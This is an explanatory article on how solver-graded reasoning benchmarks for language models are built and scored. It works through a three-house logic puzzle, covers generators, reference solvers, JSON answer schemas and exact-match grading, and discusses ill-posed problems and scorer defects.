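# Building reasoning benchmarks for language models from solvers, answer schemas and exact-match grading

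## What is a solver-graded reasoning benchmark?

A benchmark is a shared set of problems with an agreed way of marking the answers, so that researchers can compare models. A reasoning benchmark holds problems that a model should have to work out instead of recalling. Many of these benchmarks now follow one design. One program produces the problems and another solves them. The model has to reply in a fixed structure, and a short piece of code compares the reply with the stored solution, without a human grader. The design has no settled name, and papers call such tests procedural, synthetic or verifiable. The term "solver-graded" describes their most important feature, that the right answers come from a program.

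Most of the problems are kinds that computer programs have solved for decades, such as sorting a list, searching a graph or filling in a logic grid. The benchmark tests whether a language model, which writes its answer one fragment of text at a time, can solve them without such a program.

### Three houses and six clues

In *ZebraLogic*, Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 1,000 logic grid puzzles, which puzzle books often call zebra puzzles or Einstein's riddle. Their example is one of the smaller puzzles and is simple enough to follow through every stage of the process.

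Three houses stand in a row, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. The occupants are Eric, Peter and Arnold. One of them drinks milk, one water and one tea. Their hobbies are photography, cooking and gardening, again one each. There are six clues:

1. Arnold does not live in house 1.
2. Eric is the milk drinker.
3. The photographer does not live in house 1.
4. The cook lives immediately to the left of the milk drinker.
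5. Arnold is the water drinker.
6. The milk drinker does not live in house 2.

The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker (clue 4), so the milk drinker cannot be in house 1. Clue 6 rules out house 2, so the milk drinker is in house 3 and the cook is in house 2. Eric therefore lives in house 3 (clue 2). Arnold is not in house 1 (clue 1), so he lives in house 2 and drinks water (clue 5). Peter therefore lives in house 1 and drinks tea. Photography cannot go in house 1 (clue 3), so Peter gardens and Eric takes photographs.

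| House | Name | Drink | Hobby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peter | tea | gardening |
| 2 | Arnold | water | cooking |
| 3 | Eric | milk | photography |

*ZebraLogic* (2024) is the post that announced the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. In it, one of the authors reports needing about a minute and a half for a puzzle of this size, and 10 to 15 minutes for one with four houses and four attributes. Three names can go into three houses in 3! = 6 orders, as can the drinks and the hobbies, so there are 6³ = 216 possible grids and a blind guess has a 1 in 216 chance of being right. With N houses and M attributes there are (N!)^M possible grids, or about 10¹⁷ for six houses and six attributes.

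### From random seed to percentage

The process begins with a *generator*, a program that turns a template and a random seed (a number that fixes all of the program's random choices) into a concrete problem, called an *instance*. The same seed always gives the same instance, and a new seed normally gives a new one. Generators also take settings for size or difficulty. ZebraLogic's generator covers every grid size from two to six houses and two to six attributes, with 40 puzzles in the benchmark at each of the 25 sizes. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026), a test of reasoning in which new evidence can overturn earlier conclusions, defines each instance as a function of the task, the level, two settings for how arguments outrank one another, and the seed.

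The *reference solver* is the benchmark authors' program for computing the right answer to an instance. Its output is the *reference answer*, or ground truth, which the authors store and keep from the model. For the three houses, a solver could check all 216 grids and keep the one that satisfies the six clues. ZebraLogic's generator instead works backwards from a finished grid and uses a solver to confirm that no other grid fits the clues. In other benchmarks, the solver is an ordinary implementation of whatever is being tested. *DSR-Bench* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests models on data structures such as queues and search trees, and gets each answer by building the structure in code and carrying out the operations on it.

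A stored answer is usually simple. In EvalScope's *ZebraLogicBench*, a documentation page for an evaluation tool, the sample answer is a table with a header and one row per house. For the puzzle above, the first row would be "1, Peter, tea, gardening".

The model never sees that table. It gets a prompt with the background, the clues, one solved example of a different puzzle, and a form to fill in. The form uses JSON, a notation for labelled data that people and programs can both read. An *answer schema* is the description of the fields, types and permitted values that a reply must have. ZebraLogic's is informal, just a template with blanks. He and colleagues use a formal one, and software checks each reply against a declared type such as a list of whole numbers. A correct reply to the three-house puzzle looks like this:

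```json
{
  "reasoning": "Milk cannot be in house 1 or 2, so it is in house 3 ...",
  "solution": {
    "House 1": {"Name": "Peter", "Drink": "tea", "Hobby": "gardening"},
    "House 2": {"Name": "Arnold", "Drink": "water", "Hobby": "cooking"},
    "House 3": {"Name": "Eric", "Drink": "milk", "Hobby": "photography"}
  }
}
```

The *scorer* is the code that extracts the answer from the reply, tidies it and marks it right or wrong. ZebraLogic's script, which is public on Hugging Face, takes the last complete JSON object in the reply, reads the "solution" field, converts each entry to lower case, trims stray spaces and compares the entry with the matching cell of the stored table. It records the length of the "reasoning" text but does not grade it. The puzzle counts as solved only if all nine cells match. This rule, called *exact match*, gives full credit if the extracted answer equals the reference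 answer and none otherwise. If a model swaps Peter's and Eric's hobbies but gets everything else right, seven of the nine cells are correct and the puzzle scores zero, though the script reports the share of correct cells separately. A reply from which the scorer can't extract an answer is a *parse failure*, which stays in the total and counts as unsolved.

Accuracy is then the number of solved puzzles divided by the total number of puzzles. In the July 2024 announcement, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 33.4%. OpenAI's o1 reached 81.0% in the paper that followed in early 2025. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry on the official leaderboard in June 2026 was 91.7%, from o3-mini, a model by then more than a year old. It also reports 97.9% for a language model that translates the clues and passes them to a solver,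 which is a different task from solving the puzzles directly.

### Why authors build tests this way

The plainest reason is the time and money that marking takes. The study by He and colleagues put every prompt to each model three times to report how much the scores vary from run to run, which produced 166,230 replies. Marking that many by hand is hardly feasible. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) also argue that expert graders in general are too slow and too expensive for the amount of testing that goes on.

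Multiple choice is just as easy to mark, but the options can give away the answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It was right 83% of the time on TruthfulQA v2, which has two options per question, and 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options and chance is 10%. The wrong options evidently differ from the right ones in ways that have nothing to do with the question. A *shortcut* is a way to get the mark without the reasoning that the task was meant to require. This one disappears when the model has to fill in an empty grid, but others can remain.

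A third option is to use another language model as the grader. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 such models, mostly on which of two answers was better. Two of the models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were highly consistent on repeated items but favored answers based on their position in the pair. Repeating the measurement would not have exposed this bias, which for Qwen 3 8B was 19 percentage points away from an even split.

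Judges are much more accurate when they can see the correct answer. Chandak and colleagues measured how closely DeepSeek v3's verdicts on hard mathematics problems agreed with the true marks, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The model scored 0.72 without a reference answer and 0.98 with one. Much of the reliability therefore seems to come from having a trustworthy answer to compare with, whether a person or a program does the comparing. The reference solver supplies such answers in bulk, and exact match is the strictest way to use them and needs the least computation.

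Generators also help guard against memorised answers. Models learn from enormous amounts of web text, which may well include a published test. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), whose *Reasoning Gym* library has more than 100 generators with matching scorers, argue that fresh instances remove this worry. A model may still have memorised the method, however. ArgGYM has a frozen set of 1,440 instances, so that everyone can compare models on the same problems, and generators that can produce new ones whenever the frozen set looks stale.

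Benchmark designers can also control difficulty. They can lengthen the list, add nodes to the graph or add houses to the street, and see at what size a model starts to fail. In Lin and colleagues' results, o1 solved 81.0% of the puzzles overall, but its accuracy fell from 97.2% on the smallest to 42.5% on the largest.

Solver-graded problems can also be used to train models. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program grades the model's answers automatically, and the grade serves as the reward. Deveci and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, this way and raised its success rate on ArgGYM instances outside the training set from 20.4% to 53.3%. Faults in the scorer matter more in this use because they distort the training as well as the score.

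### Where the design came from

*Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced bAbI, a set of twenty toy tasks built at Facebook that already had much of this design. Its questions came from a small simulated world in which characters walk between rooms and pick things up. The program turned these events into sentences and asked about the result. For example, if John is in the playground and picks up the football, where is the football? The program could read the true answer from the state of the simulation. Weston and colleagues restricted answers to a single word or a list of words so that each could be marked right or wrong.

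*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a reading test with more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, used exact match as one of its two measures. Crowdworkers supplied the answers by highlighting a stretch of the passage. To count as an exact match, a system's answer had to equal one of the human answers, ignoring punctuation and words like "the". People taking the test scored 77.0% by this rule and 86.8% by the more lenient measure of how many words overlapped. Some of that gap must come from people choosing slightly different stretches of text for the same answer. A puzzle with one correct grid mostly avoids this problem. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) dates the first system to beat the human overlap score to September 2018.

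*The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (Markeeva, Veličković and colleagues, 2024) brought the solver and the strict comparison together for language models. It took thirty algorithms from the standard textbook *Introduction to Algorithms* and wrote out their workings as text. For insertion sort, the model receives the list 5 2 4 3 1, writes the state of the list after each step, and finishes with 1 2 3 4 5. The scorer compares the final list with the true one, character by character. For each algorithm and problem size, the researchers averaged results over five newly drawn test sets of 125 problems. They switched off code tools because programs for these algorithms are widely available online and they wanted to measure the model alone.

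They define reasoning more explicitly than most, as "a robust procedure for solving instances of a problem". The procedure may make mistakes and need not be written out, but it should behave consistently across varied instances. By that standard their results were discouraging, because a small model they trained on all thirty algorithms barely coped with inputs longer than those in its training. The later *Closed-Loop Graph Algorithm Execution with Small Language Models* (2026) splits the work between the model, which chooses one action at a time, and an outside program, which applies it. This lets the researchers measure how single wrong steps add up over a run.

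### Four places where a score can go wrong

The first is the problem itself. If clue 1 is removed from the three-house puzzle, a second grid also fits, with Arnold and his water in house 1 and Peter, the tea and the cooking in house 2. A model that gave this grid would satisfy every clue it was given but still get no credit.

The stored answer can also be wrong, because the reference solver can have bugs. *Reasoning Core* (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, 2026) checked several collections of generators and found a generator in the SynLogic library that could print constraints contradicting its stored solution.

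The answer format can also affect the score. A model may solve the puzzle but leave out a closing bracket, or having to answer in JSON may affect how well it reasons.

The last component, the scorer, can be too strict or too lenient. ZebraLogic's script marks the whole puzzle wrong if the model gives Eric's hobby as "photographer" where the table has "photography". Sileo and colleagues found a scorer in Reasoning Gym that gave full credit to any non-empty reply. Altogether, they confirmed serious defects in 13 of the 105 Reasoning Gym tasks they examined and in nine SynLogic generators.

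## How do authors write the solver that produces the answers?

These benchmarks grade each response against a stored answer, so their authors need hundreds or thousands of answers, nearly all of them correct. They produce these answers in four main ways. Some choose the answer first and build a problem around it. Some run a known procedure on random input and record the outcome. Others give each problem to a general-purpose search program, or write the problem in ordinary prose and then translate it for such a program. Benchmarks combine these methods freely, and most use a search program, if only to check the answers.

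### Trying every grid

For the three-house puzzle the solver can be very crude. This one builds all (3!)³ = 216 grids and keeps the ones that satisfy the six clues:

```
solutions = empty list
for names in all orders of (Eric, Peter, Arnold):
  for drinks in all orders of (milk, water, tea):
    for hobbies in all orders of (photography, cooking, gardening):
      house = the position (1, 2 or 3) of each value
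      if house[Arnold] != 1                    # clue 1
         and house[Eric] == house[milk]        # clue 2
         and house[photography] != 1           # clue 3
         and house[cooking] + 1 == house[milk] # clue 4
         and house[Arnold] == house[water]     # clue 5
         and house[milk] != 2:                 # clue 6
           add (names, drinks, hobbies) to solutions
if solutions has exactly one entry: store it
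otherwise: reject the puzzle
```

Here `house[milk]` is the number of the milk drinker's house in the grid under test, and each clue is one comparison. The program keeps searching after it finds a grid that fits, because a second one would mean the puzzle has no single right answer. For these clues it finds only the grid with Peter, Arnold and Eric from left to right.

The same method works on larger puzzles but takes longer. A puzzle with six houses and six attributes has (6!)⁶ possible grids, and a computer that tests a billion grids per second would need more than four years to test them all.

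Constraint solvers avoid this by ruling out many grids at once, before building any of them. In the three-house puzzle, deducing that milk can't be in house 1 removes 72 of the 216 grids. Clue 6 removes another 72, leaving the 72 with milk in house 3. Putting the cook in house 2 cuts these to 24, and putting Eric in house 3 leaves 8. Fixing Arnold's house, Arnold's drink and the photographer's house halves the number each time, so one grid remains after seven deductions, in place of 216 tests.

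On harder puzzles, deduction alone doesn't fill the grid. The solver then tries a value, follows the consequences, and undoes the choice if they contradict each other, which is called a *conflict*. Many modern solvers also work out which earlier choices caused the conflict and add a rule against that combination, so that it can't recur elsewhere in the search. A SAT (satisfiability) solver does all this with variables that are either true or false, such as "milk is in house 3". The three-house puzzle needs 27 of them. An SMT solver, such as the widely used Z3, also handles numbers and other kinds of values.

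None of this guarantees that the solver will be fast. Lin and colleagues point out that their puzzles are NP-complete, which means roughly that a finished grid is easy to check but no known method finds one quickly for every large puzzle. This hardly seems to matter at the sizes in ZebraLogic, since they ran Z3 on each of the 1,000 puzzles 32 times.

### Starting from the answer

Lin and colleagues' generator creates the answer to each puzzle first, so they don't have to solve the puzzle to learn it. The generator picks attributes from a list of 25 (always the name, plus others such as pets, nationalities or music) and fills in a grid at random. It then lists every true statement about the grid that fits one of its clue types. A clue can give a fixed position ("Eric lives in house 3"), put two values in the same house ("Arnold drinks water"), rule out a position, or give the distance and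 direction between two values. Each type has its own sentence templates.

The full list has more clues than are needed to determine the solution, so the generator removes the redundant ones. It picks a clue at random, and a SAT solver checks whether the remaining clues still allow only the original grid. If they do, the generator removes the clue permanently; otherwise, it keeps it. In the three-house puzzle, it can remove "Eric lives in house 3" because clues 2, 4 and 6 already imply it. But it must keep clue 6, which rules out the milk drinker living in house 2, because two more grids would fit without it. The generator stops when removing any remaining clue would allow another grid.

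(The printed pseudocode has a slip here and leaves the loop after the first successful removal. The paper's prose describes the full process, and the finished puzzles agree with the prose. They have 10.4 clues on average, while a grid of four houses and four attributes has 16 fixed positions alone.)

The generator needs to test each clue only once. A clue that has to stay never becomes removable later, because the later lists are shorter and can only allow more grids. The order in which clues are drawn does matter, and the generator makes simple clues, such as fixed positions, more likely to be drawn. They therefore tend to be removed early, leaving the less direct ones. Half of the clues in the three-house puzzle only rule out a house for somebody.

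The method is attractive because the clues describe the stored grid from the start. The stored answer must satisfy them unless the code that lists or words the clues has a bug, so the SAT solver only has to rule out other grids. The method also makes every clue in a finished puzzle necessary, so a model that misses one is left with at least two grids that fit and has no redundant clue for catching the mistake.

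### Running a known procedure

Some problems ask for the result of following a fixed set of steps, so the solver can follow the same steps. In one task from He and colleagues, the model starts with an empty queue, reads a list of operations such as "add 49 to the back" and "remove the front", and has to say what the queue holds at the end. Their program draws numbers between 0 and 100, carries out the operations and stores the final contents as the answer. The benchmark uses this method for 20 data structures and 35 operations, in 4,140 instances. A tree or graph can be written down in several ways, so for these the stored answer lists the nodes in a fixed traversal order.

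The stored answer is right as long as the prompt and the code describe the same procedure. The prompt must therefore specify details such as which of two items with equal priority leaves a priority queue first. He et al. put such tie-breaking rules in the prompt, along with the formulas that decide where a hash map stores each item. Some models still counted the depth of a tree in edges when the instructions asked for nodes. This was clearly a mistake given the instructions, but either count would have been defensible without them.

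*PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) combines this approach with ZebraLogic's. Its 4,800 questions are about Petri nets, diagrams that engineers use for systems in which many things happen at once. A net has *places* that hold tokens and *transitions* that move them. A transition can fire if its input places hold the tokens it needs. Firing removes those tokens and puts new ones in the output places. Suppose place A holds two tokens, place B holds none, and the only transition takes one token from A and adds two to B. The net starts at (2, 0), and firing leads to (1, 2) and then (0, 4), where it stops.

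One task asks how many different token counts, or *markings*, a net can reach within three firings. For this small net the answer is three, including the start. For the nets in the actual task, a generator grows a random net and an existing analysis program called TINA lists every marking within reach. The hard nets have about 60 transitions on average, so a computer can quickly go through the sequences of three firings, which number at most about 200,000.

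In the other tasks, Koussios and colleagues decide the answer first and build the net to match. One question is whether the number of tokens can grow without limit. To make a net where it can't, the generator gives each place *p* a positive weight α_p and keeps track of the weighted total

V(M) = Σ α_p · M(p),

where M(p) is the number of tokens in place *p*. It only adds transitions that don't raise this total. V then never exceeds its starting value, and since every weight is positive, no place can fill up forever. The authors thus have a proof of the answer before the net is finished, and can go on adding paths and loops as long as they keep to the rule. Another task asks for the smallest number of firings that brings a given number of tokens to a target place. The generator picks the number, between 140 and 170 on the hard level, and then builds a net with no quicker way.

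Building nets to order also makes it easy to balance the yes and no answers, without generating random nets until there are enough of each. But the construction may have an unnoticed flaw, such as an added path that turns out to be a shortcut, so the authors also check every stored answer with TINA and with separate proofs or counterexamples.

### Searching for the best answer

The third way is to generate a problem whose answer is unknown and use a solver to find it. This is the natural choice when the question asks for the cheapest, shortest or fastest plan. *MM-OptBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a text and one or more pictures that together describe a planning task, and asks it to write a mathematical description of the task and a program that solves it. One picture, for example, shows customers and possible sites for facilities, with the cost of opening each site,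 and the aim is to serve every customer at the lowest total cost.

The stored reference is that lowest cost, so the authors' solver has to find a plan and prove that no other plan has a lower cost. Optimisation solvers typically do this by calculating a lower bound on the cost of completing each partial plan. If that bound is higher than the cost of the best complete plan found so far, the solver discards every plan that starts with that partial plan. The choice of program depends on the problem. For medium-sized round trips through a set of cities, the script calls Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, and falls back on Held–Karp, an older exact method that finds the best routes through progressively larger groups of cities.

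Each of the 780 instances passes through eight stages:

1. Experts write guidelines for the type of problem.
2. A generator draws a structure, such as a network.
3. It fills in the numbers.
4. Experts check that the result makes sense, with a language model to help flag oddities.
5. The reference solver computes the best value.
6. Scripts write the task text, the mathematical model and the stored solution, all from one data record.
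7. They draw the pictures from the same record.
8. A final review throws out anything unreadable, inconsistent or too revealing, and the generator makes a replacement.

The solver also filters instances by difficulty. In graph colouring, connected points must get different colours, and the task is to find the smallest number of colours that works. One medium instance has 15 points and 51 connections, and the solver found that it needs five colours. If that number had fallen outside the target range for the medium level, the generator would have discarded the graph and tried again.

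Li and colleagues estimate that the benchmark took 800 to 900 hours of human work. Most of that work was writing the generators and checking that the text, picture and solver agreed. Solving all 780 instances took about 0.6 hours of processor time, or roughly three seconds each.

### Starting from the text

In the approaches so far, a program has the formal problem before any of the text is written. Authors can also write the problem in prose first, which allows richer situations than templates do. The prose then has to be encoded, or translated into variables and constraints that a solver can use. *HyperLogic* (2026), a set of Chinese logic problems, has two AI agents encode each item independently.

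The three-house puzzle shows how a translation can go wrong. A direct rendering of clue 4 is "for houses 1 and 2, if the cook lives there, the next house has the milk drinker". Lin and colleagues print essentially this formula. On its own, it allows the cook to live in house 3, because there is no next house to check, and four grids satisfy the six clues. Their footnote adds the missing constraint that the last house can't be to the left of anything, which human readers assume without noticing. The crude solver above avoids the problem because it compares house numbers, and no house has the number 4.

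*EMMA* (2026), a paper on memory for teams of AI agents, includes instructions for encoding such puzzles. Every value should have a name that no other category uses, since a word like "biking" that appears as both a hobby and an activity can corrupt the constraints without warning. If the solver finds no solution, the agent should first suspect its own encoding, because puzzle makers build their puzzles to have one. If the solver finds a solution, the agent should forbid that solution and run the solver again. A second solution suggests that a clue is missing or mistranslated.

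These checks catch many mistakes, but they miss a clue that the encoder has misread when the encoded puzzle still has exactly one solution. This error is much less likely when a generator writes the clues, because it creates the formal version of each clue first and then uses a template to turn it into a sentence.

### Are puzzles that are hard for a solver also hard for a model?

Authors who can generate puzzles of any size need a measure of how hard each one is. One of the two measures Lin and colleagues use is the size of the search space, meaning the number of possible grids. Three houses with four attributes allow 1,296 grids, and four houses with three attributes allow 13,824, so an extra house usually adds more possible grids than an extra attribute. They sort the puzzles into four groups by this number, from under a thousand grids to ten billion or more.

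Search-space size doesn't reflect the clues. A large puzzle would be easy if its clues named most of the positions. The other measure is therefore the number of conflicts that Z3 runs into. This number depends partly on which values the solver happens to try first, so they average it over 32 runs. A puzzle with no conflicts, like the one with three houses, can usually be solved by deduction alone.

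Within ZebraLogic, both measures predict fairly well where models fail. Most models in the early-2025 study struggled once a puzzle had more than about ten million possible grids or more than 20 conflicts. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model that doesn't reason at length before answering, solved 81.3% of the puzzles in the smallest group and 22.5%, 1.5% and 0% in the three successively larger groups. OpenAI's o1-preview, which does reason at length first, reasoned more on puzzles that caused more conflicts in Z3. It produced about 400 tokens (words or parts of words) of hidden reasoning per conflict up to about 20 conflicts, and the amount of reasoning levelled off beyond 30.

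Puzzles with more conflicts tend to have more clues to read and more cells to fill in, and a single wrong cell fails the puzzle. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show whether conflicts, clues or cells matter most, or whether the model searches much as the solver does.

Outside logic grids, a problem's difficulty for a solver is much less closely linked to its difficulty for a model. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) generated problems that are tedious but not difficult. In one, the model counts how often each of several words occurs in a passage, which a program can do in one pass with no search. OpenAI's o1 was almost perfect on short passages, but when it had to count three or more words, its accuracy fell below 40% once the passages were about 40 times as long as the shortest ones. Malek and colleagues attribute such failures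 partly to small errors that add up. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time.

They also took 97 well-known puzzles and made them trivial with small edits. In one original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The chameleons can never all end up the same colour, but proving this takes some thought. In the edited version, with 15 purple and 15 yellow, they easily can, because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon. The models did well on the originals and much worse on the trivial versions, although the edits would not make the puzzles harder for a solver. The models did better when the same easy problem had a new setting, such as one about football fans, so memorisation of the originals caused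 at least part of the trouble.

Newer models still differ in which tasks are hard for them. On the hard level of PetriBench, with both models at their highest effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol got 86.2% of the marking counts right and Grok 4.6 only 27.0%, but on the smallest number of firings, Grok scored 74.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 53.2%. Adding irrelevant structure to the nets lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's score far more than GPT-5.6 Sol's on questions about whether a net can get stuck.

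Solver-based measures thus seem useful for gradually making one type of problem harder, but poor for comparing difficulty across types. Koussios and colleagues likewise don't compare their difficulty settings across tasks. Li and colleagues also set their levels separately for each type of problem, using features such as how many decisions depend on each other. The average score of six general-purpose models fell from 43.4% on the easy level to 30.2% and 15.9% on the harder levels, although the solver needed only seconds for a typical instance.

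### Solvers written by AI agents

People already write some solvers with help from AI. Koussios and colleagues used OpenAI's coding agent Codex for parts of their net generator and reviewed the code themselves. With this approach, a person still designs the method, and one program produces the answers to thousands of instances. A bug in that program can spoil all of those answers, but the authors have only one program to test and repair.

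In *AutoSciBench*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) have AI agents build whole test questions in computational biology, materials science and clinical imaging, each with its own data files and code to compute the answer. An agent first writes a *concept*, which says what kind of analysis the question should test, and then a *recipe*, which includes a plan for computing and verifying the answer. It obtains or simulates the data, runs its code and stores the result. The same model then tries to solve the question three times without seeing the answer, and judges whether the question has one clear answer and how hard it is. If the question is unclear or any attempt succeeds, the agent revises it, for up to ten rounds.

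The agents use familiar methods. For one biology question, the agent simulated genetic data from a tumour and asked how many of 45 markers show a certain kind of instability. It had put the unstable markers into the data, much as ZebraLogic fills in a grid before it writes the clues. For another question, the agent ran a published prediction program on 30 protein fragments and stored the top-ranked one as the answer. The question names the program and its version so that others can repeat the calculation.

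The selection of questions is more worrying. The process counts a question as hard when no attempt matches the stored answer, which also happens when the stored answer is wrong. The judge is supposed to distinguish hard questions from wrong answers, but it is the same model that built the question. The final benchmark favours questions with the highest difficulty rating, so wrong answers that get past the judge are more likely than correct ones to be included.

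Kim and colleagues had the two models that built the questions, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also rate them from 1 to 5 on whether they have a clear answer that others can check. In computational biology, Opus's questions scored 3.08 and Sol's scored 4.08, against 2.43 for an existing benchmark made by people. In materials science, the existing benchmark scored higher, at 4.76 against 3.49 for Opus's questions and 3.93 for Sol's. The generated questions still scored higher there on overall quality, but only because that score also includes usefulness and suitability for AI agents.

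Scores from later models are better evidence. GPT-6 Astra, which came out after the questions were built, gave the stored answer on 94.0% of the questions by GPT-5.6 Sol. Few of those answers can be wrong unless the two models make the same mistakes. On the questions by Claude Opus 4.8, the best model reached only 81.8%. The remaining questions may be difficult, or some of their stored answers may be wrong, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

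Agents aren't obviously cheaper either. A question cost between $22 and $58 with Claude Opus 4.8 and between $110 and $114 with GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly for building it and for the trial solutions. The human work on MM-OptBench comes to a little over an hour per instance, but much of it went into generators that can produce further instances with little extra work. Each new AutoSciBench question has to be paid for separately, and anyone who wants to be sure of the answers has to check the code behind each one.

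## When does a problem have exactly one right answer?

Exact-match grading is fair only if a problem is *well-posed*, meaning that its rules and facts allow exactly one answer. If a problem has several correct answers, exact match accepts only the stored one and marks the others wrong. *Difficulty Rating of Sudoku Puzzles* (2014) uses the term this way and studies only well-posed Sudoku puzzles.

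### Dropping one clue

The three-house puzzle is well-posed, but it needs all six clues. If any one is removed, more than one grid fits the other five.

| Missing clue | Grids that fit | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Arnold is not in house 1) | 2 | Arnold and Peter can swap houses, taking their drinks along |
| 2 (Eric drinks milk) | 2 | Eric and Peter can swap houses, leaving the drinks behind |
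| 3 (the photographer is not in house 1) | 2 | Photography and gardening can swap |
| 4 (the cook is directly left of the milk drinker) | 12 | Three orders of people, four orders of hobbies |
| 5 (Arnold drinks water) | 2 | Water and tea can swap |
| 6 (the milk drinker is not in house 2) | 3 | The milk drinker can live in house 2, which allows two more grids |

Clue 4 matters most because no other clue links the hobbies to the people or the drinks. Without it, Eric still has the milk and Arnold the water, so Peter has the tea. Eric can't live in house 2 and Arnold can't live in house 1, which leaves three orders: Eric, Arnold, Peter; Eric, Peter, Arnold; and Peter, Arnold, Eric. The photographer can live in house 2 or 3, and the other two hobbies can go in either order, which makes four orders of hobbies. Any order of people can go with any order of hobbies, so 3 × 4 = 12 grids satisfy the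 remaining clues.

Suppose a model reasons without mistakes and picks at random when several grids fit the clues. With clue 4 missing, it would match the stored grid one time in twelve. On a test of all six damaged puzzles, it would score about 40% on average, and that score would not distinguish it from a model that reasons badly.

Lin and colleagues' generator removes as many clues as it can from every ZebraLogic puzzle while keeping the solution unique. Sudoku researchers call such a puzzle *minimal*. *Measuring Sudoku Difficulty* (Williams, 2026) defines a puzzle's margin of safety as the smallest number of clues whose removal allows a second solution, so a minimal puzzle has a margin of one. If a bug leaves a single clue out of the printed text, the puzzle has more than one solution, even though the solver confirmed that the full list of clues has only one.

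### Other ways to be ill-posed

A puzzle can also have no solution. Adding the clue "Arnold lives in house 3" to the original six leaves no valid grid, because those six clues already place Eric there. Every completed grid is then wrong, however good the reasoning. Some published River Crossing puzzles had the same fault, which is easy to find by running a solver on the clues.

An optimisation problem can have several equally good solutions. Multiplying a matrix with p rows and q columns by one with q rows and r columns takes p × q × r multiplications of single numbers. To compute the product ABC of three matrices, one can multiply A and B first or B and C first, and the choice often affects the total. If all three are 2 × 2, however, both orders take 8 + 8 = 16 multiplications. The minimum number of multiplications is unique, but two orders achieve it, so a benchmark that stores only one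 order as the answer will reject the other.

Missing information is harder to detect. The three-house puzzle says that the numbers run from left to right. Without that sentence, a reader could number the houses from the right, and the cook's house would then have the higher number of the two in clue 4. The milk drinker would have to be in house 1 and the cook in house 2, and two grids would fit, neither of them the stored one. A solver wouldn't notice the gap, because its code has to number the houses one way or the other and so reports a single solution. Only someone who compares the text with the code will see that the text says less. (Two identical prompts with different stored answers are a sure sign of the same fault.)

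### Proving that there is no second answer

The most direct remedy is to keep only problems with one answer. Running the solver again with the stored solution forbidden shows whether a puzzle has another. For the three houses, this means adding a rule that a grid may match the stored solution in at most eight of its nine cells. If no grid satisfies both this rule and the six clues, the stored solution is the only one.

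Williams does the same with the 81 cells of a Sudoku, where the limit is 80. He also proves that any two different completed Sudoku grids differ in at least four cells, so a limit of 77 works as well. In the three-house puzzle, the smallest difference is one swap, which changes two cells, so the limit could be seven.

Proving that a solution is unique can take more work than finding it. Williams measured both on 32,000 puzzles with one solution each. In one formulation, which treats the digits as numbers and compares them in pairs, the solver recorded search steps on only 1,962 puzzles. The proof took more steps than the solution on 1,573 of these. Where both tasks took at least one step, the median ratio of proof steps to solution steps was 1.64. In another formulation, with a separate yes-or-no variable for each digit in each cell, the same solver recorded no search steps on any of the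 32,000 puzzles because its preliminary simplifications were enough. The work needed for the proof depends heavily on the formulation, and it's small for puzzles of this size.

A puzzle doesn't need a second run if every entry follows from the rules without guessing, because the chain of deductions proves that no other solution fits. Two elementary Sudoku rules were enough to complete 29,658 of Williams's puzzles this way. The deductions in the three-house puzzle likewise rule out all but one of the 216 grids.

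The more serious drawback of requiring a single answer is that it limits the kinds of problem a benchmark can include. It rules out finding an example of something, producing any workable timetable, or placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, a problem with 92 solutions. Guaranteeing a single answer also makes the task a little easier, because a model that finds a grid that fits can stop without checking for another.

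### Asking for a particular answer, or for less

Authors can keep a problem with several solutions and specify which one they want. With clue 4 missing, the prompt could ask for the grid that comes first alphabetically, reading each house's name, drink and hobby from left to right. That grid has Eric with milk and cooking, then Arnold with water and gardening, then Peter with tea and photography. Exact match works again, but the model now has to both solve the puzzle and rule out every earlier grid. A model that gives a valid grid but overlooks an earlier one gets no credit, and the score doesn't show which task it failed.

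Requiring a *canonical* answer adds much less work for the model when only the notation varies. In the data-structure tests by He and colleagues, only one tree is correct and a fixed traversal order determines how to write it, so the model has to follow an instruction but doesn't have to search.

The question can also ask for only part of the grid. If clue 1, 3 or 5 is missing, two grids fit the remaining clues, but Eric lives in house 3 in both, so "Who lives in house 3?" still has one answer. But short answers are easy to guess. If a model can solve a share s of the problems and guesses on the rest with a chance g of being right, its expected score is s + (1 − s)g. The last column below gives this score for a model that can solve 40% of the problems.

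| Question about the three houses | Possible answers | Chance of a blind guess | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole grid | 216 | 0.5% | 40.3% |
| Name, drink and hobby in house 3 | 27 | 3.7% | 42.2% |
| Who lives in house 3? | 3 | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Does Eric live in house 3? | 2 | 50.0% | 70.0% |

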